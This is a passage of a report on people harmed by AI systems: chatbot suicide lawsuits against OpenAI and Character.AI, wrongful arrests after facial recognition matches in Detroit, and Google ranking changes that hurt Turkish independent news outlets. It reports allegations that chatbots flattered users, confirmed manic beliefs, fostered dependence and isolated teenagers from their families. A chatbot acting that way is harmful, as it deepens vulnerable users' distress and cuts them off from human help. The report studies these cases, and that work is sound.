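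A register of reported accounts may not have saved Anne, because it helps only after someone has reported the account. About €800,000 of her money went to an account in Turkey, and in January 2025 the police were still trying to locate the accounts that had received her transfers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025). But the payment references were visible from the start, and a bank clerk could have asked about Brad Pitt's kidney transplant without knowing her history.

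## Chatbot users who came to harm: what makes a person vulnerable

The people who posed as Brad Pitt in messages to Anne wanted her money, but in the lawsuits over chatbots, software wrote the messages. Families allege that ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, made their relatives dependent and contributed to their deaths. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replies that one of these users was in danger long before he used it. The dispute is partly about whether vulnerability comes from the person, their circumstances or the chatbot.

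### The lawsuits so far

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide after using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). One early dispute was whether a chatbot is a product. Futurism explains that technology companies prefer to call what they make a service because product liability law doesn't cover services. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no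 jury decided whether the app had contributed to a death.

The same Bloomberg Law article covers the first such case against OpenAI, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he first used ChatGPT for homework help and later confided in it about his mental health. He mentioned suicide 213 times, and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him.

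More families sued that November, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought twelve cases together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

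Florida also sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Because this charge concerns what the company told the public, the states may not need to establish why any one person died.

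### Groups on a list

The simplest way to identify vulnerable people is to list groups, such as children, old people and people with a mental illness. A company can apply a list before a conversation starts, without judging anyone's state of mind.

A list of vulnerable groups can miss many of the people in the ChatGPT lawsuits. Five of the first eight coordinated cases concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). A rule for minors would have covered two of them. Adding mental illness to the list would cover the man in Carroll (2026), *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, who has bipolar disorder and alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. But Fortune (2025) reports that some of the November plaintiffs claim to have had no earlier mental health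 problems. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, says the same of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

Age may still affect vulnerability. Two of the five people who died were minors. If minors made up a tenth of users and ran the same risk as adults, the expected number would be about 0.5. But parents may be more likely to sue over a child than over an adult son who lived alone, which would make minors overrepresented among these cases. Five deaths are also too few to establish a rate.

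### A situation anyone can enter

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object to lists of vulnerable groups on other grounds. Such lists can always be extended, and their categories overlap. They give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for her husband, and ask whether the rules for the old, the ill or the isolated should apply to her. Vulnerability can also change over time. Someone who is not vulnerable in January may be by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job.

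Xu and colleagues propose replacing the vulnerable group with the *vulnerability situation*, a combination of the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern developing in the relationship, and the setting, which includes the system's memory and whether any human is overseeing it. They describe five such situations. The table pairs each with a similar allegation from the lawsuits. Xu and colleagues did not classify these cases, so the matches are only illustrations.

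| Situation | What is at stake | How a caring reply can do harm | Similar allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety | It soothes the user, who then puts off getting help | Adam Raine's conversations continued through hundreds of messages about self-harm |
| Emotional | Control of one's feelings | It mirrors distress and intensifies it | ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did |
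| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | It agrees with a false belief and so seems to confirm it | ChatGPT encouraged a man's manic thinking |
| Autonomy | Making one's own decisions | It steers the user unnoticed, or gradually decides for them | Mathias Habib's outlook changed over three months of conversations |
| Relational | Ties to other people | It becomes easier than human company and replaces it | ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family |

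One person can be in several situations at once, and Xu and colleagues would deal with the most urgent first. They also keep a role for groups, writing that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". Among groups, age matters most, because the main danger to a child may never appear in any single conversation. Thousands of ordinary chats can teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it.

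The approach's main weakness is its breadth. Xu and colleagues cite a complaint by the research ethicists Schroeder and Gefenas that "vulnerability" is both too vague and too broad, but Xu and colleagues' own version of the concept is open to the same complaint. They say the relational situation is close to universal among long-term users of these systems. If so, the term identifies a hazard of the product but does little to show which users need help first. They also acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably do what the framework requires.

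### Vulnerability that the system creates

Xu and colleagues borrow the idea of *pathogenic* vulnerability from the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds. This kind of vulnerability arises when a response meant to reduce someone's vulnerability makes it worse, as when a chatbot designed to relieve loneliness replaces the friendships that would have relieved it. The plaintiffs make a similar argument in their petition to coordinate the cases, alleging that ChatGPT fostered dependence through a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability.

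A list of risk factors treats vulnerability as a flag, meaning something the user brings to the chatbot. The plaintiffs allege something closer to a boost, in which each conversation makes the next one more dangerous. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers, reports that messages flagged for self-harm on Adam's account increased tenfold. That fits a boost, but Adam would also have sent more of these messages if his illness was getting worse for other reasons. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare otherwise similar people who used the chatbot with its memory on and with it off.

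A chatbot's memory gives the company that runs it an unusually detailed view of a user's weak points. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe the imbalance that arises when one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine a relationship's history far better than the other. In ordinary relationships both sides forget, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system can keep everything and connect a remark about sleeping badly, a quarrel at home and a failed exam, even if the user mentioned them months apart and has forgotten some of them.

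Dorri and Zwick argue that the imbalance exists even if the company never abuses it, because a person who knows that the system remembers may censor themselves or come to rely on it. They expect the effects to be strongest in long, intimate relationships and among people who are ill or short of money. The plaintiffs' account and the situational one are therefore compatible, because a hard time in someone's life can make a system's memory dangerous. Their paper is theoretical, and its propositions still need testing.

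One of their examples is a company that cites old conversations against a customer who has no record of them. OpenAI has relied on Adam Raine's chat history in much this way, though his parents had access to enough of the chats to quote them in their complaint.

### Two European laws

One European Union law bans AI systems that exploit vulnerable people, and another requires an assessment of each victim of crime. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act and has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or the effect is to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company intended the distortion. It would still have to show that the system exploits the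 vulnerability, and the Act does not define "exploits".

The American lawsuits fall outside the Act, but they help show whom it would protect. A 15-year-old would qualify by age, and a man with bipolar disorder would probably qualify by disability. Mariah Hill's case is less clear. Her lawyers say that ChatGPT took advantage of her longing to communicate with someone she loved who had died. Grief is not a disability, and the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of relevant social and economic situations. Another ban in the Act protects everyone, but it covers only techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

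European law requires member states to assess each victim of crime individually. The 2026 Directive, which EMN Belgium lists as Directive (EU) 2026/1472, expands this *individual assessment*. The adopted text requires trained staff to begin it as early as possible, for example when the victim first speaks to the police, and to carry out a fuller one if the first shows a need. They consider the victim's characteristics, the nature and circumstances of the crime, and the victim's relationship to the offender. They must pay particular attention to victims whose dependence on the offender makes them especially vulnerable. The law presumes that all children have specific needs, but each child still gets an individual assessment.

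The Directive assesses vulnerability by group membership, situation and dependence together, which is a better model than any one of them alone. It also requires staff to update the assessment if the victim's circumstances change significantly, and to take account of the victim's wishes, including a wish to refuse special measures.

But the assessment is narrower than the chatbot cases require. It estimates the risk of secondary and repeat victimisation, intimidation and retaliation after a crime, so it could not have warned anyone about a first harm. It also requires a crime, so a European family that could not point to an offence would get no assessment under the Directive. The American families can sue without a crime, though some invoke criminal law anyway. Four of the first eight cases use *negligence per se*, in which breaking a statute counts as proof of carelessness, and the petition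 cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide.

### The misuse defence

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, which, according to TechSpot, it blamed at least in part on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. It also said he had broken its terms, which prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

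OpenAI's argument that the victim broke its terms of use resembles victim precipitation, but Wolfgang limited that idea to victims who had struck the first blow. OpenAI wrote those terms itself, and people who are thinking about suicide are the most likely to break them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to PC Gamer.

Misuse is still an ordinary defence in product law, because a manufacturer should not have to pay whenever someone does something bizarre with its product. In California, misuse defeats a claim outright only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, although a user's carelessness can reduce the damages. The hardest part of OpenAI's position to defend is its claim that the use was "unforeseeable". A company that trains a chatbot to refer people to crisis services expects some users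 to need those services, and OpenAI's systems were classifying Adam's messages as they arrived.

The argument about his earlier illness is different because it does not depend on his having done anything wrong. Anyone who sues over a death has to show that the defendant contributed to it, and a long history of suicidal thoughts is relevant evidence. A simple test is whether an argument would be just as strong if the dead person had behaved faultlessly. The argument about the terms would be weaker.

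A user's prior illness can also strengthen the case against the company. A bad reply can do more damage to a fragile person, so a company that knows a user is fragile has more reason to act. Courts in the United States generally hold that someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, even if a stronger person would have suffered less. That rule doesn't settle whether the defendant caused the injury.

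Both sides' numbers are less informative than they seem. If each of the roughly 100 referrals had followed a different one of the 377 flagged messages, ChatGPT would have offered help after about a quarter of them. But the two counts may not cover the same messages, and the number of referrals does not show what the chatbot wrote in between. The 1,275 mentions of suicide are also ambiguous because they may include referrals to a suicide hotline.

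A part of OpenAI's filing that is harder on the family says Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him (Carrier Management, 2025). This bears on causation because it suggests he felt isolated for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. But it is a distressed teenager's account, given to the system that his parents say was isolating him, and it appears in a public argument with people who are themselves indirect victims. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says it limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. A court could hardly decide the case fairly without this evidence, so secondary victimisation is better judged by how a company presents it than by whether it does so at all.

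The defence may also affect whom the public recognises as a victim. Tech Justice Law describes Mathias Habib as a healthy boy at the top of his class and says the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. He is close to Christie's ideal victim. If earlier illness weakens a claim, lawyers have good reason to put forward clients like him, and people with a psychiatric history, who may be at greater risk, will seem less deserving.

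### What it costs to assess each person

A company needs to know a lot about someone to judge whether they are vulnerable. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to take appropriate steps to find out which users are children. Both complaints may be fair, but companies usually fix the second by collecting more data.

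Xu and colleagues propose four limits on assessment. A system should infer only what its reply requires, let its assessments expire, allow users to dispute them, and prefer mild, reversible measures. For example, it need not decide that a user has psychosis to avoid confirming a belief that the neighbours are plotting against them. These limits work well within one conversation, but less well for growing dependence, which Xu and colleagues say is visible only across many conversations. A system that keeps no record of past conversations cannot detect that a user has stopped mentioning friends. It could perhaps record only how long people talk to it, which reveals less about them, but it would fail to distinguish a lonely teenager from a novelist who uses it all day.

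In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) offer some evidence that a system can respond to a situation without profiling anyone. They wrote 110 requests to an AI agent, half in the voice of someone trying to manipulate another person and half in the voice of a possible target. Compared with a general safety instruction, a filter that judged the purpose of each exchange raised refusals of manipulative requests by 33.6 percentage points and protective replies by 39.1 points. These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because they used an automated judge's scores both to decide which replies to block and to measure success. Most of the requests were also single messages, so the results are weak evidence about attachment that builds up over months.

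Errors are a serious problem at this scale. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose one in 10,000 of them, or 90,000 people, is in serious danger in a given week. A detector that recognised 90 per cent of these people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 81,000 people correctly and about nine million wrongly. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These rates are invented, but any rare danger produces a similar result. As with a bank's flags on past fraud victims, the harm from a mistake depends on what follows it, which here could be a police visit.

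Assessing users' vulnerability can also be patronising. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among some students who had nobody else to talk to. A chatbot that refused to discuss distress with anyone the company considered fragile would take away this support and might drive those people to systems with no safeguards. Doctors can sometimes detain patients for their own safety. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who has studied chatbots' answers about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that this is a power "we as a society have decided is OK". He said that chatbots have no such responsibility and mostly tell people to call a hotline.

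A company that alerts someone else takes on a small part of that power, without a doctor's training or the legal limits on detention. OpenAI notifies parents through the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. In February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to receive such notifications. The difference is reasonable, because parents already make many decisions for their children, and an adult who names a contact has agreed to the alert. But the people most at risk may have nobody to name, and some teenagers are at risk because of a parent. Under the 2026 Directive, if a crime involves a parent whose interests conflict with the child's, the child can report it without that parent's consent, and the authorities must protect the child before they inform the parent. A chatbot company will often have only the child's word that such a conflict exists.

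## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition: victims treated as offenders

The European rules on assessing victims' needs help only people whom the authorities already see as victims. In Detroit, police arrested and jailed at least three innocent people after face recognition software matched them with pictures of someone else. Their cases are well documented, but the law on victims hardly covers them.

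Face recognition software turns the face in a photo into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of known faces in a database. It usually produces a list of possible matches, each with a score. Some face will always be the closest, even if the person police are looking for is not in the database.

### Robert Williams and Michael Oliver

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security footage was dim, a hat hid part of his face, and he never looked at the camera. Police submitted a still image to facial recognition software, which returned the photo from an expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, filed for him. It gives only his side, though Detroit's police chief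 publicly accepted much of it.

A detective, Donald Bussa, put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up of six. The security consultant who viewed the line-up had not been in the shop during the theft. She had watched the same footage, knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and had a still from the video beside her as she chose. Her choice added almost no evidence to the software's match because both relied on the same poor image. Bussa requested a warrant that day without mentioning that she was not an eyewitness.

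Less than a month after a magistrate issued the warrant, Detroit restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. But the police department did not review existing warrants, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. Nobody would tell him what he had allegedly stolen. The next day detectives offered to explain if he first agreed to make a statement, so he waived his right to silence. He held the shop's image beside his face, and they saw that he was a different man. They said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in the cell, bringing the total to 30. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later but kept the right to bring it again.

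Williams says that his elder daughter turned the family portrait around because she and her sister cried whenever they saw it. The girls also played games in which he was the robber. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. His daughters are indirect victims, though not under the Council of Europe's definition.

On the day Bussa requested that warrant, police arrested Michael Oliver in another of Bussa's cases. The software had suggested Oliver as a match for a man filmed grabbing a phone. Oliver has tattoos all over his arms, and the man in the video did not. Oliver spent three days in custody.

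### Porcha Woodruff

The new rules required two further people to check each match, and they did so in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested in February 2023 on suspicion of helping with a carjacking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a search on an image from a petrol station camera produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed these to Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager agreed, but there is no evidence of how the first analyst chose her.

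The carjacked driver then picked Woodruff out of a line-up that included her eight-year-old mug shot. Unlike the consultant in Williams's case, he had spent hours with the woman police were looking for. Even so, a line-up is a weak check on a face search, because the software looks for the people who most resemble the offender. Suppose the offender is not in the line-up and half of all witnesses pick somebody anyway. If all six people look equally like the offender, an innocent suspect has a one in 12 chance of being picked. If the software has supplied a near double and the other five are only roughly similar, the chance could approach one in two.

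The detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the footage. She told a superior, tried to phone the prosecutor and spoke to the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. The magistrate released Woodruff on a $100,000 personal bond, but the charges stood for 19 days. Woodruff had had contractions in her cell and went straight to hospital on her release. Police kept her phone until the next day, and two days after the arrest the detective applied to search Woodruff's phone records without mentioning the pregnancy.

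In Robodebt, secondary harm began at the latest when the department should have known that it was wrong. In Detroit that moment is unusually easy to identify, because detectives saw the mistake before Williams's last eight hours in jail and Woodruff's 19 days under charge. The arrests themselves are part of the first harm. The later harms are secondary victimisation in all but the legal sense, because the legal definition requires an offence.

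### The lawsuits and the new police rules

Williams settled in June 2024 for $300,000, according to Fortune (2024). The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), states that the city does not admit liability. Under it, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or solely on a match and a line-up. Police need independent evidence before they can hold the line-up, the witness must have seen the crime, and nobody may tell the witness that facial recognition produced the lead. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

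In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy ruled against Woodruff. She called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff had not shown that the detective violated her rights. A valid warrant usually defeats a claim of false arrest unless the officer lied or recklessly omitted something important. The detective had not mentioned that police records listed a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, but Levy thought this was negligent at most. She did not decide whether the face search had tainted the line-up, because Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that it had. He planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025).

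A federal judge in Kentucky ruled more favourably for a plaintiff in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque, and he sued the detective who had him arrested. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide it, and it might not have helped Woodruff, because a witness had also picked her out.

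### How many people

The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. In June 2026 Robert Dillon sued several Florida law enforcement agencies over his arrest (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts his arrest among more than a dozen in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

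These 14 are only the known cases. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge, or who never learns how police found them, will not be counted. Williams found out because detectives showed him the printout. New Jersey now requires police to tell defendants when they have used facial recognition, which should reveal more cases there.

Detroit's settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and 2023. The audit resembles a crime survey more than the incident databases do, because it looks for unreported harm. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply a summary. The agreement requires auditors to notify the prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence, but it doesn't mention notifying the person arrested. Some people could therefore remain unaware that they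 are victims, even after the police have found their cases.

Detroit police used facial recognition about 100 times in 2023, 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but the number of searches does not measure how accurate each one is.

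### On the wrong side of victims' law

Victims' law divides the people in a criminal case into victims and suspects. Woodruff's case already had a victim, a driver whose car was taken at gunpoint. Police believed him, as campaigners for victims usually ask them to, and his honest but mistaken identification helped to put Woodruff, who was pregnant, in jail. In the Louisiana school case, the harm came from adults who did not believe a girl. The lessons of the two cases do not conflict, because police can believe a victim's account of what happened and still check the identification of the suspect.

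The Council of Europe's Recommendation says its measures should apply "to the extent possible" to victims whom police also suspect of a crime. That would help the girl in Louisiana, whose classmates had committed an offence against her before she hit one of them. It would not help Williams, who was only a suspect in the Recommendation's terms because he was not the victim of a criminal offence. His lawsuit was civil, and Woodruff could not establish even a civil wrong.

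Officials treat people differently depending on whether they see them as victims or suspects. A recognised victim should receive information from the first contact and an assessment of their needs. Williams could not find out why he was in jail, and staff took away the insulin syringe he needed for his diabetes, telling him a nurse would be available. As a suspect, he had other protections, including a lawyer and a hearing before a judge. These are designed to prevent wrongful convictions, and he was not convicted, but they did little about the harm the arrest had already done.

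Part B of the 1985 United Nations Declaration, on abuse of power, is a better fit because it requires a breach of human rights norms, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, not a crime. Williams has a good case under it, since he alleges that Bussa withheld facts deliberately or recklessly. Woodruff's case is harder to make, because the detective had a warrant and a witness, and tried to free her. Under Dussich's stricter definition, which requires intent, she would not qualify. Two people with similar injuries would then have a different status because of a detective's intent. The Declaration also gives neither of them an enforceable right. Williams got his money and the new police rules through an American civil rights statute.

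Research on wrongful convictions is more useful for explaining how the arrests happened than for deciding who deserves help. It has long dealt with mistaken eyewitnesses, line-ups that steer the witness, and investigators who stop looking once they have a suspect, and Detroit's new line-up rules follow the same thinking. But the laws that compensate exonerated prisoners generally require a conviction, and Lipps spent six months in jail before any trial.

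In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) draw a distinction that avoids this problem. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they treat a *harm* as a setback to someone's interests and a *wrong* as unjust treatment, which gives the person a claim against whoever did it. One can occur without the other. For example, a false positive from a cancer screening program may harm a patient without wronging them, unless the doctors ignored good practice.

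A false face match resembles that false positive. Appearing on a list of 73 candidates did not by itself harm Woodruff, and the software is supposed to produce a list of lookalikes. Williams was clearly wronged, because the report on his match carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, but Bussa treated it as a "hit". Whether Woodruff was wronged is debatable, but nobody disputes that she was harmed. A record of AI incidents could therefore include both people because they were harmed, and note separately who says they were wronged, by whom, and what a court decided.

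### Harm beyond the arrest

Algorithmic policing can also cause harm that is harder to trace to a single event than a wrongful arrest is. Van Brakel and Govaerts (2025), in *Exploring the impact of algorithmic policing on social justice*, call such harms *rhizomatic*, after plants whose roots spread sideways and send up shoots in many places. They start from zemiology, the study of social harm whether or not it is a crime, and add the roles of technology and relationships. Their examples are Amsterdam's Top400 list and the ProKid+ algorithm. On their account, these harms are collective and cumulative, and can reach people through several routes at once.

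The Detroit cases offer some support for this. The photo database includes mug shots, so anyone police have arrested once is exposed to later searches. Woodruff's line-up photo came from an arrest in 2015. This is close to a boost, since one arrest raises the risk of another. Williams says his photos are still in the state's database and that he fears a second false match. His daughters now associate the police with his arrest, which may make them less willing to ask for help if they become victims of crime.

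The collective harm falls mainly on Black residents. All three people in the known Detroit cases are Black, as the ACLU of Michigan points out, but three cases are poor evidence that the software is biased. In 2020, all but four of the 115 people Detroit police searched for were Black. If false matches usually share the suspect's race, the chance that all three would be Black is about 90 per cent, even with software that treats every group equally. US government tests, cited in Williams's complaint, are better evidence of bias. False match rates in those tests differed by as much as a hundredfold between people from different countries and were highest for West and East African and East Asian faces. But accurate software would not remove the imbalance, because the innocent people at risk are those who resemble the people police search for.

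### What to call the people harmed

Calling Williams a victim is useful because it tells officials that someone owes him something. The word is often criticized for implying passivity, but that criticism doesn't fit Williams, who sued the city and changed its rules. Another objection is that the word can presume guilt. When the only question at a trial is whether a crime took place, calling the accuser a victim assumes the answer, so lawyers often prefer "complainant" until the verdict. This objection is weaker when nobody doubts the crime. In the Detroit carjacking, everyone agreed that the driver was a victim, and the mistake was about who had helped to commit the crime.

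Calling people "survivors" credits them with having come through something, but the word cannot describe Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, who died, and it draws attention to a person's recovery instead of anyone's duty to them. Williams used neither "victim" nor "survivor" in his public statement on the settlement. He said that he and his wife would "continue raising awareness" of the technology's dangers.

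The European Union's AI Act uses the term "affected person", which is neutral about blame and would include Williams without any argument over offences. The term is also very broad. All 73 candidates in the Woodruff search were affected in some sense, and 72 of them probably never heard about it. A database that used only this term would not distinguish people who appeared on a candidate list from people who were jailed.

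The AI Incident Database prefers "alleged" and records the people involved as "alleged harmed or nearly harmed groups", although Richards and colleagues call the same people victims. The caution is reasonable for editors who rely on news reports, but there is little doubt that Williams was harmed. Police cameras recorded his arrest, and the police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The city's liability remains unproven, so "alleged" would be more accurate beside the names of those responsible than beside the harm.

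Detroit police were less cautious in writing about Woodruff. Their request for an arrest warrant used her name when describing what the woman at the petrol station had done. Judge Levy did not consider this a knowing falsehood, because the detective believed at the time that the woman was Woodruff.

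## Google's search ranking and Turkish news sites: harm spread over a public

When Google changed the software that ranks news, it harmed news outlets in Turkey, their staff, and an unknown number of readers who could not tell which articles they had missed. The victims are harder to identify here than in the Detroit case, where police knew whom they had arrested.

Turkish news sites get many of their readers through Google News and Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles. In the autumn of 2024 Bahadır Özgür, a journalist at the news site Gazete Duvar, wrote on X that changes to Google's algorithms had cut online outlets' traffic by 60 to 80 per cent. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey* quotes editors who agreed. One, from the daily BirGün, said traffic had fluctuated worldwide but independent outlets in Turkey had suffered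 most.

### How much traffic the outlets lost

The figure of 60 to 80 per cent began as a journalist's post, not a published measurement. On 31 March 2026 the International Press Institute (2026), which campaigns for press freedom, published a letter to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Letter to Google urging action on algorithmic impact on independent media* repeats the range, but only for traffic from Google News and Discover. An outlet's total loss could therefore be smaller. If it got half its readers from those services and lost 80 per cent of those readers, it would lose 40 per cent overall.

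Other figures are higher. The outlets' joint appeal, Duvar English's *An open letter to protest Google's ‘destructive’ algorithm for independent news outlets*, reports that many sites lost 98 per cent of this traffic in a single day at the end of January 2025. Halk TV, an opposition broadcaster, reported a 90 per cent drop. All these figures come from the outlets or their supporters, who had good reason to publicise the worst ones. The institute asked Google for raw traffic and ranking data, which would be much better evidence.

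Gazete Duvar announced its closure on 12 March 2025. The International Press Institute's *Turkey* calls it the "first major victim" of Google's changes, but *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025) reports that the outlet also blamed inflation. A Google spokesperson told Hayatsever and Erkoyun that the changes did not target individual websites and that the company would never manipulate results to help or harm a viewpoint.

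Even if Google is right about that, the independent outlets could still have suffered most. Hayatsever and Erkoyun cite an estimate that the government influences about 90 per cent of Turkey's media. They also report that private companies are reluctant to advertise on independent sites, which therefore depend heavily on revenue from Google. A change that treated every site alike would do the most damage to the sites with the least other income. Their vulnerability is situational, so unequal losses don't prove bias.

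In its letter, the International Press Institute suggests that Google gives most visibility to a few pro-government outlets. It notes that the losses coincided with a debate about a copyright law that might make Google pay publishers, and asks Google for evidence that the two are unconnected.

Government supporters also complain about Google. In August 2026 the pro-government channel A Haber reported that Google's latest update had held back "domestic and national" publishers and favoured sites that copy their work (Haber's *Google'dan algoritma tuzağı* (2026)). The institute makes the same complaint about copying on behalf of Halk TV. Both sides could be correct if Google's ranking rewards copying and so penalises anyone who does original reporting. But A Haber also objected that the update helped subversive groups, so the two sides would disagree about which losses harmed the public.

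### Who counts as a victim

At least four parties may have been harmed. The table shows whether each would count as a victim under the Council of Europe's definition, which requires a natural person and a criminal offence, and what else each could do.

| Harmed party | Reported harm | Position under the definition | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlets | Lost readers and revenue; one closure | Not natural persons, and no known offence | Sue Google or complain to the competition authority |
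| Their staff | Lost pay or jobs, or the risk of it | Natural persons, but no known offence | Mostly claims against their own employer |
| Their readers | Less access to independent news | Natural persons, but no known offence | Look for the outlets directly, if they know of them |
| Public debate | Fewer critical voices | Not a person | None of its own; campaigners and politicians can speak up for it |

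The outlets do not meet the definition on two counts, yet they have the best chance of a remedy. Halk TV was the first to start legal proceedings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action*. The readers are natural persons, as the definition requires, but would struggle to prove their losses in court.

Part B of the United Nations Declaration, on abuse of power, is more promising for the readers because it covers harm that people suffer collectively. Freedom of expression includes the right to receive information, but human rights law mainly binds states, not companies such as Google. The International Press Institute therefore relies on Google's public commitment to respect human rights, which a reader cannot easily enforce.

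### What companies tell investors

Whether anyone can make a company pay for a harm may affect whether the company mentions it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this using companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In theory, they should include harm to other people once it threatens to cost the company money.

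Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in them. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the 24 subdomains of MIT's domain taxonomy. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had an annual filing in force beforehand and made another regular filing afterwards, they checked whether either filing mentioned the type of risk involved.

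In half of the 1,901 incidents, neither did. The filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of *system failures*, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They covered only 2 per cent of *social system harms*, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power. The share that companies never disclosed also varied with who was harmed:

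- individuals and organisations: 41 per cent
- groups of people: 53 per cent
- society: 78 per cent

Allmendinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with two incidents from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet mentioned that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. In the other, the Turkish outlets lost their traffic, and Alphabet didn't mention a matching risk in either filing.

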